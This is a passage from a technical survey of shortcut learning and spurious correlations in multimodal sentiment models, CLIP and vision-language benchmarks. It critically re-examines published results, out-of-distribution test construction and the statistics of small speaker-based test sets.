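$$u_1=0.89z_1+0.45z_2,\qquad u_2=-0.45z_1+0.89z_2.$$

The mixtures are uncorrelated, and a decoder can recover $z_1$ and $z_2$ from them exactly. If the features are normally distributed, the mixtures are also independent.

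Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that learning to separate the underlying factors without labels is impossible unless both the model and the data have suitable built-in biases. In their experiments, the training methods achieved the properties their losses encouraged, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-separated models without supervision. Their longer paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of separation don't always agree.

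CmIR, MMCI and CaMIB all use sentiment labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the labels resolve the ambiguity correctly only if the speaker's trait is unrelated to sentiment in training. Suppose the trait correlates with positive sentiment, so that the training labels equal $z_1+0.5z_2$. The best single feature for predicting them is then the mixture $u_1$. CmIR could make $u_1$ its stable part and $u_2$ its unstable part, which would minimize the prediction, decorrelation and reconstruction losses. Equally strong noise in every direction affects $u_1$ as much as $z_1$, so the invariance loss wouldn't favor $z_1$ over $u_1$. For new speakers whose trait is unrelated to sentiment, every prediction would be off by $0.5z_2$.

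### Speakers, topics and datasets as environments

Real environments could resolve this ambiguity, because the link between $z_2$ and sentiment would vary across environments while the link between $z_1$ and sentiment stayed the same. MOSI already includes speaker labels, but treating each speaker as an environment creates a problem for IRM.

In the example of Ana and Ben, the wording rule is right on 75% of each person's positive clips and 75% of their negative ones. When the wording sounds positive, Ana's clip is positive 92% of the time but Ben's only 43%, because he is so rarely positive. Wording therefore fails the IRM condition even though it works equally well for both. Glasses meet the condition because it compares environments only where the same value occurs in both, and Ben always wears glasses while Ana never does. A single classifier that predicts a 20% chance of a positive label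 with glasses and 80% without is the best possible for each of them.

Researchers can correct part of this with inverse-probability weights that make each speaker's positive and negative clips count equally. The wording rule would then relate to the label in the same way for both speakers, and glasses would no longer predict it. IRM could then reject cues that depend on a speaker's style, such as a grimace that means displeasure in Ben and nothing in Ana. But it would still accept a representation that records both the grimace and who is making it, since the classifier could apply a different rule to each person. Speaker labels would therefore work best together with a method that suppresses identity.

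Environments are more informative when the same cues recur in many of them. MOSEI's 250 topics might work as environments, because smiles, blue walls and words such as "also" presumably occur in most of them. If smiles went with positive sentiment across topics and blue walls did so only in some, IRM could use that difference to keep smiles and drop blue walls. Each dataset could also be treated as an environment, but MOSI and MOSEI would provide only two, and both come from YouTube, so a habit common among YouTube reviewers would look stable in both.

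## Shortcuts in large pretrained multimodal models

Most of the sentiment models described so far learned from a few thousand clips. Large pretrained models first learn from much larger and more varied data, often hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. This might protect them from shortcuts, because a link between blue walls and praise that holds among a few reviewers is unlikely to hold across the web.

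Pretraining could leave a model with fewer shortcuts, replace the shortcuts in a small dataset with those in web data, or only appear to help because the test images contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. Experiments on images provide some evidence for all three.

### How a model can learn the background from captions

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that encodes images and another that encodes captions. Training moves the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the others. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, half of the loss is

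$$-\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_i,T_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_i,T_k\rangle/\tau)},$$

where $\langle I_i,T_k\rangle$ measures the similarity between image $i$ and caption $k$, and $\tau$ is a learned constant. The other half matches captions to images in the same way. CLIP can then classify a new picture without further training by choosing the most similar caption from a list such as "a photo of a flamingo" and "a photo of a vulture".

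The loss rewards any feature that helps to match pictures with captions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, prove for a simplified linear version that this can include the background. The object feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The background has prominence $\mu$ and matches the object with probability $p$. Training gives the object a weight of $1+\sigma^2$ and the background a weight of $2\mu p-1$. When the two disagree, the average score for the correct class is

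$$(1+\sigma^2)-(2\mu p-1).$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, $\mu=2$ and $p=0.95$, the weights are 2 and 2.8, so the score is −0.8 and the model usually chooses the wrong class. If the background feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formulas give an accuracy of about 98% on pictures with the usual background and 37% on the others.

### CLIP on birds, hair and baby pacifiers

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of CLIP on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Neither had been trained on these images.

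| Picture | Smaller CLIP (ResNet-50) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 91.6% | 55.6% |

The larger model has the lower worst-group accuracy, but it depends less on the background. An unusual background lowers the smaller model's accuracy by 49 points on landbirds and 33 on waterbirds, compared with 9 and 22 for the larger model. The larger model's main error is labeling many waterbirds as landbirds, whatever the background.

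Yang, Nushi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, training only the layers that map the two encoders' outputs into a shared space. Their method adds losses that separate images by class and by background. It raised worst-group accuracy to 77.5% for the smaller model and 90.5% for the larger one. But fine-tuning with CLIP's standard loss reached 77.1% and 89.7%, so the extra losses added less than one percentage point. The gains of 23 and 32 points in the paper's abstract are relative to an ordinary classifier trained on the same images. All the methods required background labels for the validation images, because training stopped where worst-group accuracy on those images was highest.

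The encoders stayed fixed, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise the birds. The pretrained models had combined it badly.

Other tests in the same paper suggest that CLIP uses different shortcuts from smaller models. Ordinary classifiers trained on CelebA often misjudge the hair colour of blond men, because most blond people in that dataset are women, but CLIP did not show this weakness. However, the smaller CLIP model recognised only 30.8% of pacifiers in pictures without a baby, about 69 percentage points lower than in pictures with one.

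### A test built from CLIP's mistakes

CLIP gained its reputation for robustness largely from tests on variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that these tests target shortcuts that models learn from ImageNet, and may miss those that CLIP learned from the web. They therefore built CounterAnimal to test CLIP for such shortcuts.

The dataset contains photographs of 45 animals from the nature website iNaturalist, with backgrounds labelled by hand. It includes only animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the hard group. There are 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs in total. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow,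 for example, but only 70.9% on grass.

Overall, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy photographs to 37.0% on hard ones. The accuracy of a network of the same design trained on ImageNet fell less, from 79.8% to 64.4%. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds.

The comparison is unfair to the CLIP model because its errors were used to choose the hard photographs. Picking the best and worst backgrounds also makes some chance variation look like a real effect. The ImageNet models had the further advantage of training on labelled examples of the same animal classes. Other CLIP models were not used in the selection, and the table pairs five of them with ImageNet models of similar accuracy on the easy photographs.

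| CLIP model and training data | Easy → hard | ImageNet model | Easy → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 → 48.7 | VGG-11 | 73.4 → 56.1 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 → 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 → 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2 → 66.3 | ResNet-101 | 81.8 → 68.2 |
| ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0 → 70.6 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 → 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 → 81.5 |

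Four of the five CLIP models do worse on the hard photographs than their ImageNet counterparts, but in three of those pairs the difference is less than five points. The largest difference, 7.4 points, is for the model with the same design as the one used for selection. CLIP therefore seems to rely somewhat more on these backgrounds than the ImageNet models do, but the difference is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

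CounterAnimal's groups differ in more than their backgrounds. The selecting model's accuracy on vultures falls from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees, but the birds' pose also changes, from spread wings in flight to folded wings when perched. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that backgrounds alone don't explain CounterAnimal's gaps. As a remedy, they tested cutting each object out of the picture and classifying it without its surroundings, which improved accuracy on all five of their datasets, including Waterbirds and CounterAnimal. However, one of their two ways of choosing the right cut-out uses the correct label, which a deployed model wouldn't have. In sentiment videos, isolating the speaker this way would remove background cues such as a blue wall, but not cues on the speaker, such as glasses.

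More pretraining data did little to reduce the drop. For ViT-L/14, it was 17.6 points with LAION-400M and 16.0 with LAION-2B, which is roughly five times larger. It was 9.4 points with DataComp-1B, a carefully filtered collection about half the size of LAION-2B. Larger models also had smaller drops.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that many models share the same shortcuts. Across 89 image models, those that relied on typical cues most in certain classes tended to do so in the same classes as other models (average correlation 0.69). Training a new final layer on ImageNet on top of CLIP's fixed encoder also made the model significantly less robust. A large model fine-tuned on MOSI could pick up MOSI's shortcuts in the same way.

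*From What to How* (2025) describes weaknesses more specific to CLIP. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but much worse with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with pictures that contain writing.

### SpuriVerse: errors in answering questions

CLIP chooses from a list of captions, while newer vision-language models answer questions about a picture. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for such models from the mistakes of GPT-4o:

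1. **Errors.** GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. **Suspected shortcuts.** GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious cues. Human annotators reviewed them and accepted 194.
3. **Synthetic pictures.** For each accepted question, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. If an umbrella had misled the model into answering "rainy", for example, both sets would show sunny weather, but only one would contain umbrellas.
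4. **Check.** A question stayed in the test if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max.

This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation. Each has its original question and ten synthetic versions with the cue, for 1,364 questions in total. In about 70% of the kinds, the cue is either the most prominent thing in the picture or an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles held by someone who is walking.

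The check is weak because each set has only ten pictures. If the cue had no effect and all three models independently answered half of the pictures correctly, about a third of the questions would still pass by chance. The human review is therefore an important safeguard.

In the preprint, the best of 15 models scores 37.9% on the original questions, and the best closed-weight model scores 37.1%. In the published version, Yang, Lee and colleagues report a best overall score of 35.0%. The table shows selected results from the published version.

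| Model | Original questions | Synthetic versions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions. A model that just couldn't interpret the pictures should score close to chance, so something is biasing the models towards particular wrong answers.

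But selecting questions by one model's errors lowers other models' scores even without shortcuts. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones correctly, and one question in five is hard. Both models are 81% accurate overall, but most of the questions the first model gets wrong are hard, so the second model's accuracy on those questions is only about 40%. Comparing the original questions with randomly chosen ordinary ones therefore exaggerates the effect of the cues. A better comparison would use other GPT-4o errors that the annotators did not attribute to a shortcut.

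This selection lowers GPT-4o's score the most, since GPT-4o had already failed every original question once. It scores lowest on the original questions but third-highest on the synthetic versions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current models would do.

Prompting GPT-4o to describe potentially misleading features and avoid relying on them also helped. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 80.5% to 78.6%. The model can evidently detect some of the right evidence but doesn't always use it.

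An earlier benchmark, MM-SpuBench, tests models with direct questions about which feature best identifies an object. Yang, Lee and colleagues counter that the feature a model selects may not be the one it uses to identify the object.

### What fine-tuning on shortcuts teaches

Yang, Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models and tested them on kinds of shortcuts that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows accuracy on the original SpuriVerse questions and on ordinary questions.

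| Fine-tuning data | Llama, SpuriVerse | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, SpuriVerse | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic versions | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

The gains suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts in general and to attend to the whole picture. They are large even allowing for a test of only about 25 questions per run.

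Another possible explanation is that a model learns to reject whichever answer looks most obvious, because the cue suggests a wrong answer in every synthetic example. The guessing rate of 40.7% fits a test with 78 two-option and 46 four-option questions. On such a test, a model that rejected the tempting answer and guessed among the rest would get all the two-option questions and a third of the others right, for an accuracy of about 75%.

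That is close to what the fine-tuned models achieved. Accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, fell by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama, as expected if they had learned to reject the obvious answer. But a model that always did so would have lost more, so both models probably learned something about the pictures too. Adding questions in which the umbrella does accompany rain would show how much they learned.

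### Benchmarks that don't need the image

A model can also score well without using the picture, as early visual question answering models did. The basic check is to remove the image and ask the same questions. If a share $k$ of the questions can be answered from the text and the model guesses the rest with success rate $c$, its accuracy without images is

$$A_0=k+(1-k)c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{A_0-c}{1-c}.$$

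If a model scores 50% without images on four-option questions, $k$ is one third. If it scores 80% with images and still answers that third correctly, its accuracy on the remaining questions is 70%. The 80% score therefore overstates how well it interprets images.

A benchmark is flawed if a model can score well on it without images, but that model may still use images when it has them. Pretraining makes this flaw more serious because a model that has learned more facts can answer more questions from the text alone. Scores may then rise from one generation of models to the next without any improvement in vision. Replacing each image with one that changes the correct answer is a stricter test, because a model that relies on the text will keep giving the old answer.

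### Routing sarcasm and sentiment to debiasing experts

Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, adapted subtraction to large models for posts that combine text and a picture. In MMSD2.0, their sarcasm dataset, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs occur unusually often in sarcastic posts. Their main method works as follows:

1. **Context.** A pretrained model identifies the words that carry the core meaning and masks them. Attention scores locate the important parts of the picture, which the method then alters. The remaining text $\hat t$ and picture $\hat i$ should contain mostly spurious context.
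2. **Categories.** The method compares the probability of the correct label given the whole post with the probability given each remainder alone. These comparisons determine whether a training post needs debiasing for text, image, both or neither.
3. **Experts.** A general expert trains on ordinary posts. A text expert and an image expert also train on the remainders, but with the wrong label.
4. **Routing.** A smaller model, the router, predicts which experts a new post needs.
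5. **Combination.** If the router selects all three, the result is

$$\tilde p=p_{\text{general}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{image}}+\beta\,p_{\text{text}},$$

with the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tuned on validation data.

Because the labels are wrong, this addition works like subtraction. If the remainder of a post suggests sarcasm with probability 0.8, an expert trained on reversed labels should give "sarcastic" a probability of about 0.2, so adding its output favours "not sarcastic".

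However, the rule in step 2 doesn't distinguish harmful context from uninformative context. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 given the whole post and 0.5 given each remainder, both remainders count as harmful under the rule, even though 0.5 is what one would expect from uninformative context.

Wu, Huang and Wu fine-tuned two large models and compared their full method with simpler ones. One simpler method subtracts the remainders' predictions from the ordinary model's prediction, and another uses only the training with wrong labels. The table shows accuracy.

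| Method | Qwen2-VL, sarcasm | Qwen2-VL, sentiment | InternVL2.5, sarcasm | InternVL2.5, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.7% | 69.8% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| Subtraction | 87.7% | 71.5% | 86.3% | 71.5% |
| Wrong-label training | 88.1% | 70.8% | 86.3% | 71.5% |
| Experts and router | 88.4% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 71.9% |

The full method gains 0.8 to 2.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning and takes about three times as much computation to train and to run. On sentiment with Qwen2-VL, adding a router to plain subtraction did slightly better, at 72.6%. The main results come from the datasets' ordinary test sets, so they don't show whether the method helps when "weather" is no longer correlated with sarcasm.

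The router rarely selects debiasing. Of 569 sarcasm test posts that the rule marked as needing it, the router sent 499 to the general expert alone. A router that always followed the rule would raise Qwen2-VL's sarcasm accuracy from 88.4% to 92.4%, but 92.4% isn't a realistic target because the rule uses the correct label.

### Tone, transcript and voice

Image-and-text posts don't test how a model responds to a person's voice. A model that accepts recorded speech could judge emotion from the tone or only from the words. People usually sound pleased when they say pleasant things, so ordinary recordings often can't show which the model uses, and a model that ignores tone could score well on them.

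A better test has actors say the same sentences with different emotions. If each sentence occurs equally often with four emotions, a model that uses only the words will be right 25% of the time. The Japanese recordings of Ihori and colleagues follow this principle. Their speech-enabled language model became more accurate when it was given labelled examples of the speaker, and it must have used the sound to do so. But the experiment doesn't show whether a general-purpose assistant would rely on the tone when it contradicts the words.

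Testing for an effect of identity requires the opposite design, with the words and expression fixed and the voice changed. Let $f(t_i,a_i^A)$ be the sentiment score for sentence $i$ in voice $A$. Over $n$ sentences, the average shift and the average size of the change are

$$D=\frac1n\sum_i\big[f(t_i,a_i^A)-f(t_i,a_i^B)\big],\qquad |D|_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_i\big|f(t_i,a_i^A)-f(t_i,a_i^B)\big|.$$

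If the voice raises half of the scores by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5, $D$ is zero but the average absolute change is 0.5. Comparing voices that differ in gender or accent would measure the effect of the group a speaker seems to belong to. To measure the effect of individual identity, researchers would need to compare people of the same gender, age and accent. Software that converts one voice into another may also change the expression, so human listeners should check that the converted clips sound as pleased or annoyed as the originals.

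A model can also receive a speaker's identity as text. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 labelled more non-sarcastic sitcom lines as sarcastic when they were given the characters' names, but that result doesn't show how a familiar face or voice would affect them.

Pretraining also makes it harder to ensure that a test speaker is new to the model. A speaker-disjoint split of MOSI keeps a test reviewer's clips out of the fine-tuning data, but the videos came from YouTube, and a large model may have been pretrained on them or their transcripts. Wang, Lin and colleagues similarly note that CLIP's training data already contained some image tests meant to be out-of-distribution. Even if the pretraining data included nothing by the reviewer, it may have included other, mostly negative reviews of the film, which would let the model predict a negative opinion from the title. Testing on new recordings about films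 released after pretraining would rule out both possibilities.

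## When debiasing helps and how far the tests can be trusted

Debiasing papers use different baselines and often different test data, so their published gains can't be ranked directly. The closest thing to a common test is the out-of-distribution (OOD) version of MOSI, on which Mai and Han compare seven models. Acc2 in the table leaves out neutral clips.

| Model | Debiasing | Text encoder | Acc7 | Acc2 |
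|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MM | None | BERT | 40.3 | 78.1 |
| CLUE | Subtracts the words' direct effect | BERT and GloVe | 41.8 | 79.9 |
| ITHP | None | DeBERTa | 41.3 | 81.3 |
| KAN-MCP | None | Not stated | 41.8 | 81.5 |
| MulDeF | Front-door adjustment and subtraction | Not stated | 42.9 | 81.5 |
| GEAR | Gives less weight to easy clips | BERT | Not reported | 82.1 |
| CmIR | Keeps features that survive noise | Probably DeBERTa | 48.5 | 84.4 |

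MulDeF (2024) uses front-door adjustment during training and subtraction at test time. KAN-MCP (2025) compresses and cleans the features of each modality but does no causal debiasing.

CmIR leads by 2.3 points. But ITHP and KAN-MCP, which don't address shortcuts, beat CLUE and roughly match MulDeF. Either debiasing adds little or the rows differ in other ways that matter more.

### How an out-of-distribution set is made

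Sun and colleagues built the MOSI OOD set in 2022 to test CLUE. For each word $w$, let $\phi(w)$ be the share of clips containing it that are, say, negative. The aim is to divide the dataset into a main part and an OOD part whose shares differ by a chosen amount $\Delta(w)$. The distance from that aim is

$$V=\sum_w\Big|\,\big|\phi_{\text{main}}(w)-\phi_{\text{OOD}}(w)\big|-\Delta(w)\,\Big|.$$

If 70% of the main part's clips with "movie" are negative and $\Delta$ is 40 points, a share of 30% in the OOD part would add nothing to $V$. The search works as follows:

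1. Split the data at random.
2. Swap some samples between the two parts and recompute $V$.
3. Keep the swap if $V$ has fallen. Occasionally keep a swap that raises $V$, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat many times, accepting harmful swaps less and less often.

The published pseudocode has the wrong sign in step 3. As printed, it would accept every harmful swap, and the search would move at random. This is probably a misprint, since the word counts Sun and colleagues show for MOSEI do differ greatly between the two parts.

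For MOSI, the search produced an OOD test set of 12 videos. Sun and colleagues drew another 12 from the main part for an in-distribution test set, leaving 59 for training and 10 for validation. These numbers add up to MOSI's 93 videos, so apparently no video was split between sets.

Nearly all the speakers in both tests are therefore new to the model. If a model has learned to associate glasses with negative opinions, either test can expose the error with these unfamiliar speakers. The difference between the two scores depends on the associations between words and sentiment, the shortcut that CLUE was designed to remove. It doesn't measure how well a model performs on new speakers.

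Changing the words in a test set can also change its balance of labels. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (Zhong, Huan and colleagues, 2025) defines the out-of-distribution (OOD) problem in this field as a shift in words together with the shift in labels it causes. If positive clips are rarer in the test set than in training, a method can improve its results by slightly lowering every sentiment score it predicts.

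Zhong and colleagues also object that existing word-based test sets mix OOD clips with ordinary ones. If only half of the clips break the links found in the training data, a method that gains four points on those clips and nothing on the rest will show an overall gain of two points. Detecting a two-point gain takes about four times as many clips as detecting a four-point gain. Their repartitioned datasets keep almost the same number of training, validation and test samples as the originals.

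### Two test sets in one table

The scores for Self-MM and CLUE in Mai and Han's table match those in the 2022 paper after rounding. GEAR's scores match those on the text test that Sun, Ni and colleagues made by balancing each word between positive and negative clips. The table therefore seems to compare GEAR on one test set with the other models on another.

Both papers tested Self-MM and CLUE, which allows a fairer comparison. The scores are again Acc2 without neutral clips.

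| Model | MOSI, links changed (2022) | MOSI, words balanced (2023) | MOSEI, links changed (2022) | MOSEI, words balanced (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MM | 78.1 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 80.6 |
| CLUE | 79.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| GEAR | – | 82.1 | – | 82.3 |

Self-MM scores three points higher on the balanced MOSI set, so this set appears to be easier. GEAR's lead over CLUE shrinks from 2.2 points in the mixed table to 1.0 when both are evaluated on the same test.

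CLUE's advantage over Self-MM nearly disappears on the balanced sets, from 1.8 points to −0.1 on MOSI and from 5.0 to 0.5 on MOSEI. This could be because CLUE's subtraction can reverse a word's influence as well as remove it. Suppose "movie" is negative 70% of the time in training. A model that predicted positive for every "movie" clip would be right on 70% of them if the link were reversed in the test, but on only 50% if the word were balanced. Sun and colleagues searched for the strength of the subtraction between 0 and 2.5, and values above 1 can cause this reversal.

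The results may also differ because the two papers trained on different clips or used different sentiment models. The later paper doesn't specify which model it combined with CLUE. Still, CLUE should be tested on more than one kind of OOD test, because its benefit seems to depend heavily on how the test was made.

### How much comes from the text encoder

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* reports that ITHP uses DeBERTa, a more recent pretrained language model than BERT. Mai and Han list both DeBERTa and BERT for their text features and say they follow ITHP's practice, but they don't specify which model CmIR used on the OOD set.

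Replacing Self-MM with ITHP raises Acc2 by 3.6 points on ordinary MOSI (84.9% to 88.5%) and by 3.2 points on the OOD set. That is more than CLUE adds to Self-MM. Both models score about seven points lower on the OOD set than on ordinary MOSI, so ITHP judges sentiment better but is not noticeably less dependent on the links between words and sentiment in the training data.

The encoder can't account for all of ITHP's lead, because the rest of the design differs too. Mai and Han's plain model, without the causal losses, reached only 85.8% on ordinary MOSI, presumably with the same encoder as CmIR. A better text encoder also doesn't stop the other modalities from misleading a model. In one MOSI clip with a label of −2.4, ITHP was right when given only the words and wrong when also given the voice and face.

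A rough calculation helps separate CmIR's robustness from its general accuracy. From Self-MM to ITHP, each extra point on ordinary MOSI comes with about 0.9 points on the OOD set. CmIR scores 1.1 points above ITHP on ordinary MOSI, so on this trend it would score about 82.3% on the OOD set. It scored 84.4%, which is 2.1 points higher. However, two models are a weak basis for a trend, and 2.1 points is about six clips in a test set of 12 videos.

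Acc7 provides better evidence for CmIR. ITHP falls from 47.7% on ordinary MOSI to 41.3% on the OOD set, while CmIR falls only from 49.8% to 48.5%. CmIR's 7.2-point lead on the OOD set amounts to about 20 clips.

The comparison still lacks OOD results for a plain model with CmIR's encoder. CLUE and GEAR would also have to be retrained with that encoder to test whether CmIR's debiasing method is better than theirs.

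### Sampling error with few speakers

A test accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent clips has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 84% accuracy on the 686 clips of MOSI's ordinary test set, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a 95% interval would extend about 2.7 points either way.

Clips from one video are not independent, since a mumbling or sarcastic speaker can cause a whole series of errors. If a video has $m$ clips and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's being right on any two of them, the standard error grows by a factor of

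$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

None of the papers compared here reports $\rho$, so the table uses two modest values. It also assumes 84% accuracy and an OOD set of 284 clips, a size estimated from MOSI's average of almost 24 clips per video.

| Test set | Independent clips | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MOSI, 31 videos | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| MOSI OOD, 12 videos | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.9 points |

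Even the drop between CLUE's two MOSI tests is uncertain for a single model. When neutral clips count as non-negative, Self-MM scores 84.1% on the in-distribution test and 76.7% on the OOD test. The 7.4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points if the clips are independent and 4.8 if $\rho$ is 0.05. The MOSEI tests are much larger.

#### Comparing two models on the same clips

Two models usually find the same clips difficult, so comparing them clip by clip is more precise than comparing two separate accuracies. Let $b$ be the number of clips that only the new model gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one does. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and when it is small its standard error is roughly

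$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

A one-point gain on ordinary MOSI corresponds to seven clips. If the new model corrects eight of the old model's errors and makes one new error, McNemar's test, which uses only these two counts ($b$ and $c$), gives a p-value of 0.04. If it corrects 34 errors and makes 27 new ones, the gain is the same but the p-value is 0.44. Readers can't tell these cases apart from published accuracies alone.

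McNemar's test also assumes that clips are independent, but resampling whole speakers does not. Researchers draw speakers at random, with replacement, keep all of each speaker's clips, and compute the difference between the models. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the gain.

With only 12 videos, a simple count of the videos on which a method did better or worse is easier to interpret. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to two about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as nine to three 15% of the time.

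#### Why more training runs aren't enough

Neural networks trained from different random starting weights, or seeds, give different scores. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of the gain between runs and $\sigma_{\text{speaker}}$ its spread between speakers, the standard error with $k$ runs and $m$ speakers is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{speaker}}^2}{m}}.$$

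Suppose the spread is 1 point across runs and 8 points across speakers. With 12 speakers, increasing the number of runs from 10 to 100 lowers the standard error only from 2.33 to 2.31 points. The remaining error can shrink only if the test includes more speakers.

On the same assumptions, a test would need about 500 speakers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain, and about 125 for a two-point gain. Testing on all 89 MOSI speakers in turn would give the same chance of detecting a gain of about 2.4 points. MOSEI has enough speakers to detect smaller gains.

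Training runs can still vary a lot. Mai and Han tested several models on features corrupted by noise. On MOSEI, the accuracy of an information-bottleneck model called C-MIB rose from 73.1% to 86.5% when the noise level increased from 50% to 70%. Extra noise shouldn't help, so the likely cause is unstable training or tuning.

### Which papers provide these checks

Sun and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a significance test for CLUE. Sun, Ni and colleagues average GEAR's results over three seeds and report a p-value below 0.05 from McNemar's test against all the other models. This claim can't apply to every test set, because MAG-BERT slightly outscored GEAR on MOSI's OOD audio set.

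Mai and Han average their results over five runs. They also trained CmIR and ITHP with ten seeds each and compared them with a t-test. The p-values for Acc2 were 0.004 on ordinary MOSI and 0.0006 on MOSEI, so CmIR's advantage on those clips is unlikely to be due to a lucky run. They report no such test for the OOD set, although the claim about shortcuts depends on CmIR's advantage there. None of the three papers resamples by speaker.

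If a method improves several models, that is some evidence that it works, but less than it seems. A few test speakers who happen to suit the method can raise the scores of all its base models. MCIS, which subtracts label and context bias, improved the models of Yang and colleagues by an average of 1.16 points on MOSI, or about eight clips. SuCI improved results in all 25 comparisons, but those gains are likewise far from independent.

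### What went wrong in visual question answering

Research on visual question answering met these problems earlier. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined how researchers used VQA-CP, the benchmark in which the common answers change between training and test. They identified three faults:

- **Exploiting the construction.** Most published methods relied on knowing how the benchmark was made. A model could score well by inverting the training answers, for example by saying "yes" wherever "no" had been common.
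- **Choosing models on the test set.** VQA-CP had no separate OOD validation set, so researchers used the test set to select their models.
- **Retraining for the ordinary test.** Researchers measured ordinary accuracy after training the method again on a more balanced dataset, which hid what the debiased model had lost.

Teney and colleagues showed that very simple methods, including one that generated answers at random, could beat the best published results on some types of question. Answering at random doesn't improve a model's understanding of pictures, so those scores had to come from the way the benchmark was built.

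Sun and colleagues tuned CLUE on in-distribution validation data, which avoids the second fault. However, they subtract the text's effect for the OOD test but not for the ordinary one, which comes close to the third. The weaker results on balanced words would also fit the first fault.

The second fault can make a method look better when it isn't. If 50 settings of a method are equally good and their test scores vary by one point through chance, the best will score about 2.2 points above the average. Mai and Han chose CmIR's settings with 50 random trials on validation data, which is sound practice. They then varied the settings on the OOD test set itself, and Acc2 fell as low as 79.7% with the weakest noise, below ITHP's 81.3%. CmIR's advantage therefore depends partly on its tuning, and a fair comparison would give every method the same number of trials.

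#### Gains from irrelevant cues

A method can also work for a reason its designers did not intend. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied methods that teach a model to look at the parts of a picture that people consider relevant, which had improved accuracy on VQA-CP. When they replaced the relevant regions with random or irrelevant ones, accuracy improved by a similar amount. They concluded that the extra training objective kept models from overfitting to the questions. A simpler penalty that used no information about where to look came close to the best results.

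Why these methods worked determines where else they will work. If a speaker-based method helps only because it reduces overfitting, it may help just as much on data where speaker and sentiment are unrelated, and it may leave the model as dependent on speaker identity as before.

Few of the sentiment papers include this kind of control. For SuCI, the control would compute speaker prototypes after shuffling the speakers' names, which would keep the prototypes on a realistic scale.

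#### Ordinary training done well

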